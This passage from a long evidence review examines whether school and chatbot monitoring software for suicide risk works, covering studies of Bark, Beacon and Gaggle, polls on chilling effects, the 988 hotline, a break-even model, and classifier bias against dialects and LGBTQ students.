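The best evidence from Neosho is a single case. Tracy Clements, who ran the district's counselling, was sceptical of Beacon when the company offered a trial. Within weeks, she received an alert that a student had searched for how much of a medicine would kill someone. She couldn't reach the parents, so she drove to the house, where she saw pills and a glass of water on the kitchen table. Clements came to believe Beacon identified students in distress earlier than the district's other methods did, including sociable, successful students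 who hid it. But she had started building a community mental health task force before Beacon arrived, and she doesn't give the software full credit.

Littleton Public Schools in Colorado had six student suicides in one four-year period and has had two since the pandemic, according to the district's account in EdTech Magazine (2025). The district invested in monitoring after relying on it during school closures. If eight deaths fell at random into two periods of equal length, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time, so the drop could be due to chance. Littleton also employs someone full-time to investigate alerts, and any real improvement may be due as much to that person's work as to the software.

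Thousands of districts use monitoring software, so some will see suicides fall after they buy it even if it has no effect. Those are the districts that appear in press releases and trade magazines, because a district where suicides rose has little reason to write about its software.

### Testing Bark against its own alerts

Software that identifies students before a crisis does not necessarily prevent the crisis. Sumner and colleagues, a team from Bark and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, studied 227 students whose school accounts had set off a severe self-harm alert between July 2019 and May 2020. For each alert, trained reviewers had confirmed that the student wrote something indicating an imminent or recent suicide attempt or self-harm.

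The researchers matched each of these students with five others (1,135 in all) who had not had a severe alert but went to the same school, came under monitoring on the same day, and used email, documents and the browser about as much. Matching on use was sensible because a student who types more has more chances to set off an alert.

The researchers then counted how many of eight kinds of earlier alert each student had, among them cyberbullying, drugs, depression and profanity. Their main result was an *odds ratio*, which compares the odds of an event in two groups. The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. After adjustment for age, sex, amount of online activity and the tone of the messages, students with five or more kinds of earlier alert had 78.64 times the odds of a severe alert compared with students who had none (95% confidence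 interval 34 to 180). The ratio rose from about 4 for one kind of earlier alert to 34 for four kinds.

The outcome is itself a Bark alert, so this result is weaker evidence that Bark can predict suicidal behaviour than it looks. Bark might flag a student's grim short stories for violence, profanity, sexual content and depression, and later send a severe alert about a story with a suicidal narrator. If a reviewer mistook the narrator for the student, the case would raise the odds ratio even though the student had never been in danger. Conversely, a student who attempted suicide without writing about it on a school account would count as having had no crisis, and could even be one of the matched controls.

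To validate Bark, researchers would need an outcome that Bark doesn't produce, such as hospital treatment for self-harm. Comparing Bark's output with more of its own output can show whether it is consistent, but not whether it is accurate. Sumner and colleagues acknowledge that they had no such outside data and knew of no research linking young people's online records to health records on suicide.

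The odds ratio is also less useful for singling out students than it looks. The researchers chose five controls for every case, so their data can't show how common severe alerts are among all students. Suppose one in 10,000 students with no earlier alerts goes on to have a severe one. With an odds ratio of 79, the rate among students with five or more kinds of earlier alert would be about 0.8%, so more than 99 in 100 of them would never have a severe alert.

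The study does help somewhat with sorting alerts. When the researchers put all eight kinds into one model, depression, profanity and sexual content still predicted a severe alert, while earlier viewing of self-harm material did not clearly predict one. The profanity result is awkward for districts such as Evergreen, which switched off its profanity alerts. Swearing may be a weak sign of how a student is coping over several months, but it's still a poor reason to interrupt a counsellor. A vendor could use it to rank other alerts without notifying anyone about it.

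### What school staff told RAND

People who respond to alerts may see benefits that are not reflected in death statistics. Researchers at the American research organisation RAND interviewed dozens of school staff, parents and others for a December 2023 report on suicide monitoring. They also talked to health care providers and advocates, according to K-12 Dive. School staff and health care providers told them that the software had identified students at imminent risk of suicide whom the school's other prevention programmes would probably have missed.

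These cases, like the rescues that Gaggle's customers describe, are better evidence of detection than of prevention, and interviews can't show how common they are. Some alerts led to the wrong response. In an essay for Time, the RAND researchers recounted a teacher's story about a school that suspended a student with mental health difficulties instead of sending the student to a counsellor.

RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks, as The Independent reported in March 2025. Districts have therefore spent years paying for software without knowing whether it works, though the lack of studies doesn't show that it fails. Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the RAND authors, told reporters that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school that has too few counsellors. If he is right, software that could save lives in a district like Littleton could do nothing where nobody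 has time to follow up.

The RAND researchers urged districts to track what happens to students after an alert. They also asked vendors to share data so that others could evaluate the effect on students, according to CSBA's *New research explores the use of AI tools in identifying students*. In their February 2024 Time essay, they wrote that no study had followed up flagged students to see whether they had really been at risk, or measured how many at-risk students the software missed. The American Academy of Pediatrics also judged in January 2025 that there was too little data to know how well these tools identify students at risk. In March 2025, The Independent reported that no independent study had shown a measurable fall in suicide or violence. The Beacon preprint came out in April 2025, but it doesn't fill this gap because GoGuardian appears to have had a role in it.

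### Following up after an alert

The closest thing to an independent follow-up is a survey of parents. In *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, Burke, Bettis and colleagues (2025) surveyed users of MMGuardian, an app that monitors a child's phone, soon after it had sent them a suicide alert. Of the 217 parents in the final sample, 32% said they first learned from the alert that their child might be at risk of suicide or self-harm. About 70% had opened the alert within five minutes.

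Most parents responded in ways that clinicians would recommend. About three quarters asked the child directly about suicidal thoughts, and about a third searched for dangerous items at home or locked them away, which lowers the risk of suicide when someone is in danger. Few punished the child. 62% thought the alert had improved their relationship with the child, though about a quarter thought it had damaged the child's trust in them.

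These results probably make the app look better than it is. The researchers wanted to study reactions to a perceived danger, so they excluded parents whom the alert hadn't worried, who were the most likely to have received a false alarm. Of the 290 parents who completed most of the survey, 73 did not report any concern. The researchers did not ask the children for their views or include a comparison group of families without the app. Three quarters of the children had already received mental health treatment, so their parents may have been better prepared than most. Still, the survey shows, as the Bark study could not, that parents can learn something new from alerts and that many then act on it.

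A randomised trial would be a much better test. A vendor could draw lots to decide which schools on a waiting list get the software first, and researchers could compare deaths or hospital visits between the two groups. Because suicide is so rare, the trial would need about two million students with the software and two million without, each followed for a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 26% drop from a rate of 0.01% a year. It would need even more if suicides cluster in particular schools. If hospital visits for self-harm were 30 times as common as suicides, about 65,000 students in each group would be enough.

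Vendors monitor enough students to study whether monitoring predicts or prevents harm. Bark said in 2021 that its school product covered more than five million children. Linking alerts to medical records is harder, because it would mean sharing very sensitive information about children to find out whether collecting it was worthwhile. A trial could avoid much of that problem by comparing total hospital visits between groups of schools, without identifying any student.

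### A hotline that people choose to call

The 988 crisis line, which Americans in distress can call or text, is a useful comparison because people contact it by choice. The line had existed since 2005 under a ten-digit number and switched to three digits in July 2022. In April 2026, Vishal Patel of Harvard Medical School and colleagues published an analysis of the switch's effects in JAMA. They used death records from 1999 to June 2022 to project how many people aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide without the change. Up to December 2024, they projected 39,901 deaths, and 35,529 occurred, which is 11% fewer (HealthDay, 2026).

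That projection alone would prove little, since suicides might have fallen anyway. But the researchers also compared states by how much their use of the line had grown:

| | Rise in answered calls per month | Suicides among people aged 15 to 34, compared with projection |
|---|---|---|
| Ten states with the largest increases | 146.2% | 18.2% lower |
| Ten states with the smallest increases | 23.6% | 10.6% lower |

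The 7.6-percentage-point difference between the two groups better indicates the extra calls' effect than the headline figure of 11%. Suicides fell almost as far below the projection in the low-growth states as they did nationally, which suggests that much of the national drop had other causes or that the projection was too high.

Patel and colleagues also ran the kind of check the Beacon study needs. Suicides among people over 65, who are less likely to use the line, were down by only 4.5%, and cancer deaths showed no reduction, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *988 lifeline tied to 11% drop in youth suicide deaths*. Shastri (2026) reports in *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* that England, which had no comparable line in those years, saw no similar change. Leaving the pandemic years out of the projection didn't change the result.

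The study still can't prove that 988 caused the fall. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental health policy researcher at Syracuse University, pointed out in Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* that states where more people called may also have been investing more in suicide prevention generally. Much the same objection applies to the districts that chose Beacon. But the 988 result held up in several tests that could have shown it was a coincidence, and its size is more believable. A 26.4% effect from Beacon would be more than twice the full 11% drop that followed a national programme costing about $1.5 billion.

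Someone who calls a hotline has already decided to seek help, so false alarms are much less of a problem than with monitoring. But a hotline can't reach people who never call. Ueda-Ballmer surveyed adults under 50 about where they might turn for mental health support, and far more named generative AI than 988. For those people, a chatbot that persuades them to call could be valuable. However, the 988 study measured the effect of a national launch, so it doesn't show how many people would call because a chatbot displayed the number.

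## How people behave when they know they are watched

When a chilling effect keeps people in danger from writing about it, the monitor misses them and they lose whatever good the writing would have done. Many young people trust chatbots with sensitive subjects, and monitoring could weaken that trust. *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics* (Vilcarino, 2026) describes a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 people aged 9 to 17, in which 29% had turned to a chatbot for guidance on a sensitive or intimate topic. In another poll that year, 38% of students said it was easier to talk to AI than to their parents, according to K-12 Dive.

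### What students tell pollsters

A widely repeated figure is that 60% of students hold back their true thoughts because of monitoring. It comes from a June 2021 online poll of 420 students in grades 9 to 12 for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit that campaigns for civil liberties online. Students were asked whether they agreed with a statement that began "I do not share my true thoughts or ideas" and gave monitoring as the reason.

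CDT's *Sustained Surveillance* (2021) reports that 58% of students who said their school used monitoring software agreed. CDT's *Student Activity Monitoring Software Polling Research Slides* (2021) gives the size of that group as 319. Among all 420 students, 53% agreed. CDT's *Student Activity Monitoring Software* (2021) rounded the 58% to six in ten, and THE Journal's *Student Device Monitoring a Threat to LGBTQI+ Students, Student Expression* reported it as 60% of students in general.

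Of the other 101 students, who said their school did no monitoring or didn't know, 36% also agreed that they held back because of monitoring. Some may have been thinking of their parents or social media companies, and others may tend to agree with any survey statement. The gap of 22 percentage points between the two groups is therefore a better guess at what school monitoring adds than the full 58%. The guess is still rough. With only 101 students in the smaller group, the true gap could be anywhere from about 11 to 33 points, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

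The answers are also weak evidence about whether monitoring leads students to hide suicidal thoughts. CDT defined monitoring broadly, including recording when a student logs in and watching screens during class, as well as reading emails and searches. A student who keeps a rude opinion of a teacher out of a shared document counts the same as one who hides suicidal thoughts. When the pollsters asked students who disliked monitoring why, only 8% of the answers mentioned an effect on what they did online, while 29% called it a breach of privacy and 24% called it creepy.

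A year later, CDT's *Hidden Harms* (2022) found that the share holding back had fallen to 48% of students at monitored schools. That ten-point drop is larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. Students may have been getting used to the software. But the share who said they were more careful about what they searched for barely changed, from 80% to 78%. Searching carefully could mean avoiding pornography on a school laptop, which most schools would count as a success, or not looking up how to get help. Teachers were also guessing about this, but two thirds of those in the 2022 poll thought monitored students were less likely to visit websites that might help them.

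Some students get around the software instead of keeping quiet. In the poll published by CDT (2023), 41% said they used workarounds to avoid monitoring or to reach blocked content. Most of this may be harmless, since students have many reasons to want a blocked site. Moving a private conversation to a personal phone is also very different from telling nobody, because the student is still talking to somebody.

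### Trouble and police contact

Students who have seen what happens to others have more reason to hold back. CDT has asked students at monitored schools about this every year since 2022. The later figures come from CDT (2024) and CDT's *Hand in Hand*, which covers a summer 2025 poll.

| Students at monitored schools who said that | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring got them or another student in trouble for something online | 46% | 42% | 45% | 39% |
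| Monitoring led police to contact them or another student | 22% | 26% | 20% | 18% |
| Number of students answering | 348 | 849 | 1,129 | 888 |

These percentages show how many students know of someone, including themselves, whom monitoring got into trouble, not how many got into trouble themselves. The question covers "you or another student at your school", so one arrest that a whole school hears about could produce hundreds of yes answers. In Lawrence, Kansas, only 18 of more than 1,200 flagged incidents went to the police. A fifth of students can therefore know of a case of police contact even if few alerts lead to one. The 2022 question was also broader than the later ones, because it counted contact from "a police officer or other adult" over a suspected crime.

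Knowing about a case may affect what students disclose more than how often such cases actually happen, because students decide what to type based on what they have heard. Among those who knew of police contact in 2023, 32% said monitoring had flagged something that could put a student at risk of self-harm. A student who has seen that happen to a friend has a reason not to write down the same thoughts. LGBTQ students report more trouble than their classmates do.

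Students also hear about monitoring that leads to help. In 2022, a third said that a counsellor or another adult had contacted them or someone they knew about mental health concerns that monitoring had raised, and 54% of teachers at monitored schools knew of referrals to a counsellor, therapist or social worker. Nobody seems to have asked whether knowing of such a case made students more or less willing to write about their troubles. Some do become more willing, like the Highline student who typed out what was happening to her because staff would read it.

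### How much support monitoring has

Many of the people affected approve of monitoring. In 2021, 66% of teachers and 62% of parents agreed that its benefits outweighed privacy concerns. Agreement among parents fell from 63% in 2022 to 55% in 2023. The share of students comfortable with monitoring rose from 50% in 2021 to 63% in 2022, fell to 52% in 2023 and 49% in 2024, then rose again in 2025. The increase from 2021 to 2022 may be partly due to a change in the poll's wording from "monitoring software" to "student activity monitoring".

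Students' support for monitoring depends heavily on its purpose and timing. In the 2022 CDT poll, 78% of students were comfortable with it for finding urgent threats to other people, and 66% for finding students in a mental health crisis. While 63% were comfortable with monitoring during school hours, only 30% were comfortable with it at all times. Yet 12 of the 14 companies in the 2024 census monitor around the clock. Suicide prevention is a good reason to do so, because students also get desperate at night.

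Students also care who reviews their activity. While 68% were comfortable with school counsellors doing so, 50% were comfortable with police and 35% with staff of the monitoring companies. Parents ranked them similarly, with 76% comfortable with counsellors and 42% with company staff. This counts against putting an outside reviewer between chatbot users and the people who know them, although the students were rating school vendors, not an independent safety service.

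Burke, Triplett and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes Toward School-Based Surveillance of Adolescents’ Social Media Activity*, surveyed 206 young adults aged 18 to 22, 205 parents, 77 teachers and 41 school administrators about software that scans students' public social media posts. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, average support was 3.8 among the young adults, 4.8 among the administrators and 4.9 among both parents and teachers. The young adults' views were also the most polarised.

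In open-ended survey answers, supporters in every group mostly cited school safety. Opponents doubted that the software worked, thought it violated privacy, or feared that schools would misuse the data or discriminate. Young adults also worried that students would stop trusting their schools and that constant surveillance would wear people down. Burke, Triplett and colleagues collected the answers in October 2019, before the pandemic put a school laptop in most homes, and many of the young adults had already left school. Still, the lukewarm support among young adults, the group closest to students in age, is notable because public posts are about the least private thing a school could scan.

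None of these polls can measure a chilling effect. A student may approve of monitoring in general and still hide things from it. People are also poor judges of what they would have written if nobody had been watching, and those who most fear exposure are the least likely to admit it to a pollster. Measuring the effect requires comparing what similar people disclose under different conditions.

### A promise of confidentiality

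The best experiment on teenagers is nearly 30 years old and is about confidentiality with doctors. For *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997), Ford and colleagues recruited 562 students at three suburban high schools in California, 92% of those in the classes they visited. They randomly assigned each student to hear a recording of a visit in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised confidentiality with exceptions, or didn't mention it. The students then said anonymously what they would tell this doctor and whether they would come back.

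| | No mention | Promise with exceptions | Complete promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to disclose sensitive information | 39% | 46.5% (both promises combined) | |
| Willing to return | 53% | 62% | 72% |

The result for return visits is solid, but the result for disclosure of sexuality, drug use and mental health is weaker. The probability of so large an effect on disclosure arising by chance is 2% in the trial's own regression, but about 9% in a simple comparison of the two percentages.

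The middle column is the most relevant to a monitored chatbot, which could honestly promise privacy except when somebody's life is in danger. Students who heard about exceptions were less willing to return than those who heard an absolute promise, but more willing than those who heard nothing. A company might therefore lose less trust by explaining a narrow exception than by leaving users to guess. This inference goes a little beyond the trial, because a doctor who doesn't mention confidentiality differs from a program that announces it is scanning for danger, and students who hear a recording for a few minutes are not in distress. The students also reported only their intentions, which often fail to predict what people do.

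Other medical evidence fits this result. In *Confidentiality in health care* (1993), a survey of high school students, 86% of those with a regular doctor would go there for a physical illness, but only 57% would go there with questions about pregnancy, AIDS or drugs that they wanted to keep private. The survey also found that 68% had concerns about privacy at a school health centre. *A Matter of Trust*, a review of confidentiality in treating minors, finds that even brief conversations about confidentiality appear to make teenagers more willing to raise sensitive topics, but most have never had one with their mental health provider. Similarly, in 2022, 83% of parents and 78% of students who used school devices remembered signing a form about them, but only 47% of those parents and 39% of those students remembered it explaining how the school would track activity.

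### Mental health questions with a name attached

Employers who screen staff for mental illness face much the same problem as a school vendor, and researchers have measured what people disclose to them rather than what they intend to disclose. *Mental health screening amongst police officers* (Marshall, Milligan-Saville and colleagues, 2021) compared two surveys of 90 Australian officers. The police force ran the first under the officers' names and might offer a follow-up assessment to those with many symptoms. Within six weeks, university researchers asked the same questions and promised to keep the answers from the employer. The officers had reported to their employer only 76% of the symptoms they reported to the researchers.

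The officers with the worst symptoms hid the largest share of them. The third with the fewest symptoms had declared 84% of them to the employer, and the third with the most had declared 70%. Marshall and colleagues conclude that the employer can't fix this by lowering the score at which it offers help. A chatbot monitor would have the same problem, because lowering its threshold flags more of what people write but can't detect what they leave out.

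Part of this pattern could be an artefact. Symptoms go up and down, so an officer who had a bad week during the second survey could land in the severe group and look as if they had hidden something in the first. The employer's survey also always came first, and it may have made officers think about their mental health and report more the second time. Only 90 of the 694 invited officers finished both surveys. The officers most worried about disclosure may have skipped them, in which case the true amount of hiding is larger.

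A study of British troops in Iraq avoids some of these problems by comparing different people at the same time. In *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012) alternated anonymous questionnaires with ones that asked for a name, service number and address. Of those who answered anonymously, 4.8% had probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), compared with 1.7% of those who gave their names. For common disorders such as anxiety and depression, the figures were 22.9% and 18.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

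The PTSD result rests on 15 people in one group and five in the other, so its size is very uncertain. But writing down a name was enough to change some answers, even though Fear and colleagues had promised both groups that no commander would see their answers and that nobody would refer them for care. Soldiers in the anonymous group were also more likely to say that getting help would make them look weak (47% against 34%). *The mental health of the UK Armed Forces*, a later review, describes a pooled analysis of 19 studies in which anonymous surveys of infantry units again found more PTSD than identified ones.

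### Talking to a machine

People may open up to chatbots partly because no person seems to be there. Gale Lucas and colleagues tested this in *It's Only a Computer* (2014) by having an animated character on a screen interview participants. They told some participants that a computer controlled the character and others that a person did. Those who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid to disclose things about themselves, tried less hard to make a good impression and showed sadness more intensely. A study cited in *Medical and Welfare Officers beliefs about post-deployment screening for mental health disorders* offers similar evidence. Among ordinary patients, a computer questionnaire detected mood disorders more accurately than interviews with family doctors did, though a questionnaire may also contain better questions than a hurried doctor asks.

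In Lucas's experiment, participants were more open because they believed no person was there. A notice that human reviewers may read a conversation could therefore remove some of the openness that makes the conversation worth monitoring. A notice that a classifier scans the conversation, and that people see it only if the classifier finds a serious danger, might reduce openness less. Lucas and colleagues didn't test that distinction, and their participants didn't risk a visit from the police.

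The most direct test would be to randomly assign chatbot users different notices about who may read their messages and compare what they disclose. One group could see no notice, while others could be told about automated scanning, human review, or alerts to a parent or the police. Researchers would need to measure disclosure without relying on the monitor's own flags, for example by having clinicians read a sample of consenting users' conversations. Chatbot companies routinely use random assignment to compare versions of their products. Until somebody publishes a large experiment like this, estimates for chatbots have to rely on studies of doctors' offices, barracks and search engines.

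### Searches after June 2013

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, which revealed how much internet traffic the agency could collect. The surveillance had been going on for years, but the public learned about it suddenly, so researchers could compare behaviour before and after.

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2017), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker tracked Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries before and after the 2013 Snowden revelations. Searches fell for terms that people had rated as likely to get someone into trouble with the US government. Outside the United States, searches for terms rated as personally sensitive fell too. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on topics related to terrorism and found an immediate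 drop after the revelations, followed by a change in the longer trend.

These studies record what people did, which makes them a useful check on polls, but other events in the same month could also explain the changes. Interest in terrorism follows the news, and the Boston Marathon bombing had happened only two months earlier, so some decline by June was likely anyway. Marthews and Tucker's comparison between sensitive and ordinary terms handles this problem better than a simple before-and-after count. Neither study could follow individuals, so a person who switched to a more private search engine would look the same as one who stopped searching. It is also much easier to give up reading about terrorism out of curiosity than to give up asking for help when desperate.

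OpenAI has the data for a similar study. Its policy of referring some users to the police became far better known in February 2026, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. If the weekly share of users who express suicidal thoughts fell then, while ordinary use stayed the same, that would suggest a chilling effect. If the share didn't change, critics of monitoring would have less to worry about. OpenAI would need to use the same classifier throughout, because a stricter one would also lower the share.

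### Apps that parents install

Research on parental monitoring apps is mostly surveys, which make it hard to tell whether an app affects a child or a child's troubles lead parents to install the app. Arup Kumar Ghosh and colleagues surveyed 215 parents and their teenagers for *A Matter of Control or Safety?* (2018). Parents who gave their children little autonomy were the most likely to use the apps, and teenagers with online victimisation and peer problems were more likely to have one on their phone. It is more natural to explain the second finding by parents installing the apps after something goes wrong than by the apps causing bullying. Similarly, a correlation between app use and low trust would not show that the apps damage trust, because families with little trust may be more likely to buy one.

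Children dislike the apps. In *Safety vs. Surveillance* (2018), Ghosh and colleagues analysed 736 reviews that children had posted about 37 of them. Three quarters of the reviews gave one star, and many children complained that the apps invaded their privacy and harmed their relationships with their parents. People who post reviews are often angry, and many of these apps also block games and limit screen time, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of being watched. Most parents in the MMGuardian survey thought a suicide alert had helped their relationship with the child. Both results could be right if children resent an app day to day but are sometimes glad afterwards that the app alerted someone.

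Older research on families gives a reason to take trust seriously. In *Parental Monitoring: A Reinterpretation* (2000), Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr studied 703 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents. Parents who knew more about their children's lives had better-adjusted children, and earlier researchers had taken this pattern as evidence that supervision helps. But parents learned much more from what their children chose to tell them than from tracking or questioning. The link between parents' knowledge and children's adjustment is also a correlation, and well-adjusted children may have less to hide. If the finding about how parents learn holds, an app that makes a child confide less could leave parents knowing less overall, even with its alerts.

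### A break-even example

Monitoring can deter people from confiding, so a monitor must protect enough people to make up for that loss. Suppose 100 people at risk of suicide would all confide in an unmonitored chatbot, and that the conversation alone would keep 10 of them from serious harm. Now suppose the company adds a monitor and tells users about it, and 20 of the 100 stop confiding. The conversation protects 8 of the remaining 80, so the monitor must protect at least two more to break even.

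If the monitor catches half of the 80, it produces 40 correct alerts. The response to those alerts therefore has to protect 2 people in 40, or 5%, whom the conversation would not have protected anyway. More generally, let *d* be the share of at-risk users who go silent, *b* the share whom an unmonitored conversation protects, and *s* the monitor's sensitivity among those who still confide. The share of correctly flagged people whom the response must additionally protect is

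*h* = *db* / ((1 − *d*)*s*)

With a sensitivity of 50%, this gives:

| At-risk users who go silent | Chatbot protects 10% | Chatbot protects 20% | Chatbot protects 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 4% | 9% |
| 20% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 40% | 13% | 27% | 53% |

The value of the chatbot's own reply, *b*, matters as much as the number of people who stop confiding in it. A school document doesn't reply, so *b* is close to zero and almost any help that monitoring brings is a gain. As chatbots get better at helping people in distress, monitoring has to help more to justify driving the same number of them away. If a chatbot leaves people worse off, *b* is negative, and those who stop confiding in it benefit.

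The example assumes that people who go silent get no help elsewhere. If half of the 20 talked to someone else who protected them equally well, the monitor would have to protect only one person in 40. The example also assumes that people who go silent are typical of people at risk. If they would have benefited twice as much as average from the conversation, the monitor would have to protect four in 40, or 10%. This is a real concern because the police officers who hid most had the worst symptoms.

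False alarms also raise the break-even point. If wrongly flagged users suffered harm equivalent to losing one of the 100, it would rise from 5% to 7.5% in the original example. The calculation also assumes that people confide either everything or nothing, but many would keep talking and leave out the worst part. The chatbot's reply would then be less useful, and the monitor would miss more cases.

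The assumption that a fifth of chatbot users would stop mentioning suicide is not absurd. In the trial with recorded doctors, students who heard no promise of confidentiality were 16% less likely than the others to say they would disclose sensitive information, and 21% less likely to say they would return. The police officers withheld 24% of their symptoms from their employer. The soldiers who gave their names were about two thirds less likely to report probable PTSD. None of these numbers measures the share of chatbot users who would stop, which could be near zero if the response is mild, such as a hotline banner.

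In the example, the company's statistics would also leave out the 20 at-risk people who wrote nothing. The company would report a sensitivity of 50%, because it would find 40 of the 80 people who wrote something, but it would have found only 40% of the 100 people at risk.

### Where the evidence disagrees

Polls and experiments both show that some people disclose less when they think someone may identify them, but they differ on how many. About half of students in the polls say they hold back. In the trial with recorded doctors, only around one student in 13 disclosed less on sensitive topics, and the soldiers reported common disorders at similar rates with and without their names. The most likely explanation is that the polls count every small act of caution, and most of these have nothing to do with a crisis. The experiments suggest that the effect is small for things people can admit fairly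 easily and large for things they are ashamed of. If so, the average effect is a poor guide to how much less people disclose about suicidal thoughts, which can carry a lot of shame.

The effect is far from total. In a single year, Gaggle flagged more than 1,000 documents for suicide in Vancouver, Washington. Some of those students had surely forgotten about the software or never knew of it. Others may have been too upset to care who was reading, so questionnaire results from calm, healthy students may not carry over to an emergency. But monitoring could also mainly silence people at an earlier stage, when talking is easier to put off and help might do the most good.

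The findings on teenagers are a better guide to whether adults will become more guarded than to how much. The police officers, the soldiers and most of the people searching Google were adults, and they too became more guarded. But teenagers worry that a doctor will tell their parents, and students risk discipline for what they write in a school account, while adults are more likely to fear losing their job or custody of a child, or a visit from the police. Some of those consequences are worse than anything a school counsellor would do, so an adult could have more reason to keep quiet.

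Adults also have more choice. A student often can't refuse the school's laptop, while an adult who dislikes one chatbot's monitoring can switch to another, or run an open model on a personal computer where no company sees the conversation. Those who leave may then talk to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. But an adult who has picked a trusted contact in advance has agreed to the alert and knows who will get it, so the monitoring may discourage disclosure much less than a school's does. Comparing what users write before and after they name a contact would begin to test this, though people who choose to name one are probably already more open.

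## Who is flagged wrongly and who bears the consequences

Monitoring can hurt some students more than others because the software watches them more (exposure), because it misreads their language more often (classification), or because adults respond to the same alert by treating them more harshly (response).

An average error rate can hide differences between groups. Suppose a district has 8,000 students in group A and 2,000 in group B, and one in 200 students in each group is at acute risk of suicide. The monitor flags 90% of the at-risk students in both groups, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the other students in group A and 2% in group B.

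| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Students at acute risk | 40 | 10 |
| True flags | 36 | 9 |
| False flags | about 80 | about 40 |
| Precision | 31% | 18% |

Group B has a fifth of the students but a third of the false flags. The vendor could truthfully report an overall false positive rate of 1.2%, which wouldn't show this disparity.

Differences in how much the software scans and how the school responds would multiply the gap. If the software also scanned twice as much of group B's writing, and the school called the police over twice as large a share of that group's false alerts, a harmless student in group B would be about eight times as likely as one in group A to have the police called over a false alert.

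### Students with only a school laptop

The evidence is fairly clear that students who rely on school devices are more exposed to monitoring. In 2021, 71% of teachers told CDT that their school monitored the devices it issued, and 16% said it monitored students' own. CDT's *Hand in Hand* reports that by summer 2025, among teachers at schools with monitoring, 90% said it covered school-issued devices and 29% said it covered students' own. Cai points out that students without a private device have little choice but to use school accounts for everything, so the software monitors their personal lives as well as their homework.

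Students who have their own devices can still be monitored on them. CDT's *Survey Research on Parent, Student, and Teacher Experiences* (2023) found that 46% of teachers at Title I schools, which get extra federal money because they serve many low-income families, said their school monitored personal devices, compared with 30% at other schools. At monitored schools, 79% of Black students and 77% of Hispanic students had charged a phone from a school device, compared with 69% of white students. About half of the students who had done this said the phone began syncing or downloading to the school device, though that doesn't show that a monitoring company read anything.

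More scanning produces more correct alerts as well as more false ones. If monitoring prevented many suicides and did little harm, students with their own laptops would be at a disadvantage because they are scanned less. But they could still choose to write on a school account, while students who have only a school laptop cannot avoid being monitored.

### How a word or a dialect becomes a warning sign

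A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled and gives weight to whatever distinguishes one label from the other. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools against online abuse, showed how this can bias a classifier against harmless text. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in their training data but in only 0.5% of all comments. If a tenth of all comments were toxic, 60% of those containing "gay" would be toxic (0.03 × 0.1 / 0.005). A classifier with little other evidence about the word will learn to associate it with toxicity and score "I told my mum I'm gay" as if it were an insult. Dixon and colleagues reduced the problem by adding harmless text containing such words to the training data.

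The labels used to train a classifier can be wrong when the text is in a dialect. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on standard collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. People labelling the tweets called fewer of those in this dialect offensive when the researchers told them which dialect each tweet was probably in. Part of the classifiers' error therefore came from human labellers who had misjudged the tone.

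Gaggle trains its classifiers on its reviewers' hurried decisions, so the classifiers could have the same problem with dialect, though nobody outside the company has tested this.

Commercial classifiers still had these problems several years later. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The services often relied on words such as "black" to detect hate speech. They wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs, replies that challenged hate, and content about Black, LGBTQ, Jewish and Muslim people. They also missed hate expressed indirectly, especially against LGBTQ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

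A school product with the same faults would flag a student who quotes an insult to report it and miss a bully who avoids slurs. But detecting hate speech differs from detecting suicide risk, and "I want to die" can set off a classifier without any identity word. These audits are therefore better evidence about alerts for bullying and threats than about alerts for suicide.

### Gaggle's keyword change

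Gaggle's keyword list included "gay" and "lesbian", so its software could single out LGBTQ students without a classifier. The software compared students' messages with a dictionary of thousands of words, according to reporting by The 74 that LA School Report republished. Gaggle maintained that it needed the two words. One critic complained that the company's partnership with The Trevor Project, a suicide prevention charity for LGBTQ youth, made criticism easier to deflect.

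In early 2023 Gaggle removed LGBTQ terms from its keyword list. Downes reports in *Gaggle Drops LGBTQ Keywords from Student Surveillance Tool Following Bias Concerns* that the company cited greater acceptance of queer students in schools. This reason hardly addresses the main complaint, which was that alerts could out a student to adults who were not accepting. GoGuardian told EFF that it had also removed such terms.

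The change should have reduced false alerts, but it couldn't stop monitoring from revealing which students are gay. The alerts that Vancouver, Washington, released by mistake began in October 2023, months after Gaggle's announcement, and they exposed what at least six students had written about their sexuality or gender. If software flags a document because its author is depressed, and the document also says that the author is transgender and afraid to tell anyone, the alert is correct but still outs the student to whoever opens it.

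### What newer language models get wrong

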